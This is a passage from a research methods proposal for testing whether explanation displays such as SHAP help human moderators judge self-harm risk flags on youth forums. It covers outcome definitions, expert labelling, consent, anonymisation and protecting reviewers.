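The first term is the average effect of the arm. The second allows some reviewers to be more cautious than others, the third allows some to respond more strongly to a particular display, and the fourth allows some cases to look more worrying. Leaving out the third term would make the results look more certain than they are. Researchers would fit the model separately for true cases and false alarms. They could test SHAP against the score first, and against random highlights only if the first test succeeds, so that they don't have to correct for running two tests.

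These numbers are optimistic because freezing histories at the first flag will leave more users with a single item. At most a quarter of the forum's users have more than eight items, so there may be only about 50 true cases with long histories. A convincing answer for those users will probably require data from several forums.

### What counts as a true case?

The simplest rule counts a flagged user as a true case if they disclose SIB within a fixed period, such as 90 days. This matches what EARLY-SIB is meant to predict and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the earlier posts. But it misses people who never disclose, and miscounts those who leave the forum or whom a moderator helps in time.

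These mistakes make a real effect look smaller, though they don't obviously favour any arm. Suppose 8% of the "true" cases are detector errors, and reviewers escalate 40% of those regardless of the display. A rise from 60% to 70% would then appear as a rise from 58.4% to 67.6%, and the experiment would need about a fifth more true cases. Having two trained people read each disclosure post would avoid this with little extra work.

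An expert panel could also rate each frozen history without seeing the score, the explanation or what happened later. These ratings would help judge whether a moderator should have acted, but they can't establish who was at risk. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), for example, one psychiatrist labelled 516 posts without interviewing the writers or knowing their histories or outcomes, and the paper describes its results as agreement with a clinical rubric rather than a measure of suicide risk.

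Judging decisions against a panel's ratings might also bias the test towards SHAP. If experts and SHAP both pick out the saddest posts, reviewers who follow SHAP will agree with the experts even when both are wrong. Later disclosure should therefore be the main standard, with the panel's ratings as a second analysis. If the best arm differs between the two, the forum's answer depends on which standard it uses.

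Asking people directly would be better than either. For *A Picture May Be Worth a Thousand Lives* (2023), participants agreed to share a year of Facebook activity and completed the Columbia scale, the instrument behind Blum and colleagues' labels. Participants counted as high risk if they answered yes to any of the four questions about more severe risk. An experiment with similar volunteers could check whether the results hold for people who never disclose anything in public. But the volunteers would differ from anonymous teenagers, and the model would first need testing on the volunteers' posts.

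### Consent and protection

Users of an anonymous forum wrote their posts for peers, and showing their whole histories to 24 research participants is a new use that needs its own approval. Blum and colleagues' agreement with the helpline also restricts access to the data.

Miller and colleagues' trial is a good model for studies where researchers know who the users are. They obtained consent from clinicians and patients, with assent and a guardian's consent for patients under 18, and replaced personal identifiers with synthetic ones. *Integrating Patient-Generated Digital Data Into Mental Health Therapy* cites research in which patients and therapists stressed consent and transparency.

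On De Kindertelefoon, asking a guardian for consent could harm the teenager by revealing that they had written there. It seems better to start with an adult forum whose members can opt in. If an ethics committee allows the study to use old posts from a youth forum without individual consent, the forum should at least announce the study and let users withdraw. Reviewers should work on a secure system that prevents copying, and none of them should be moderators who might recognise a user.

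A post can identify its writer even after names are removed, because a search engine may find a distinctive sentence. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* notes that verbatim quotation can identify someone who never agreed to appear in a paper. Publications should therefore use invented examples. Rewriting the posts used in the experiment would protect users further, but researchers would have to recalculate the scores and attributions, and might accidentally remove the features that the original scores depended on.

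The study also needs a plan for users who may still be in danger. Using histories at least a year old makes current danger less likely, but reviewers should be able to alert the forum's real moderators at any time. No decision in the experiment should by itself trigger contact with a user, and reviewers should never see random explanations for live users.

Seventeen hours of reading about distress is a lot to ask, especially of volunteers who have been through something similar. Sessions should be short and paid, and reviewers should have someone to talk to afterwards and be free to skip a case or leave without giving a reason. The analysis should record skipped cases, because reviewers may skip more of the worrying ones in some arms. Employers should get only combined results, so that no moderator risks their job by taking part.

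Reviewers also need to know in advance that some of the scores and highlights will be wrong. Researchers can withhold which ones until the end, then explain the placebo to everyone so that a moderator who spent a week trusting shuffled bars doesn't take that habit back to the forum.
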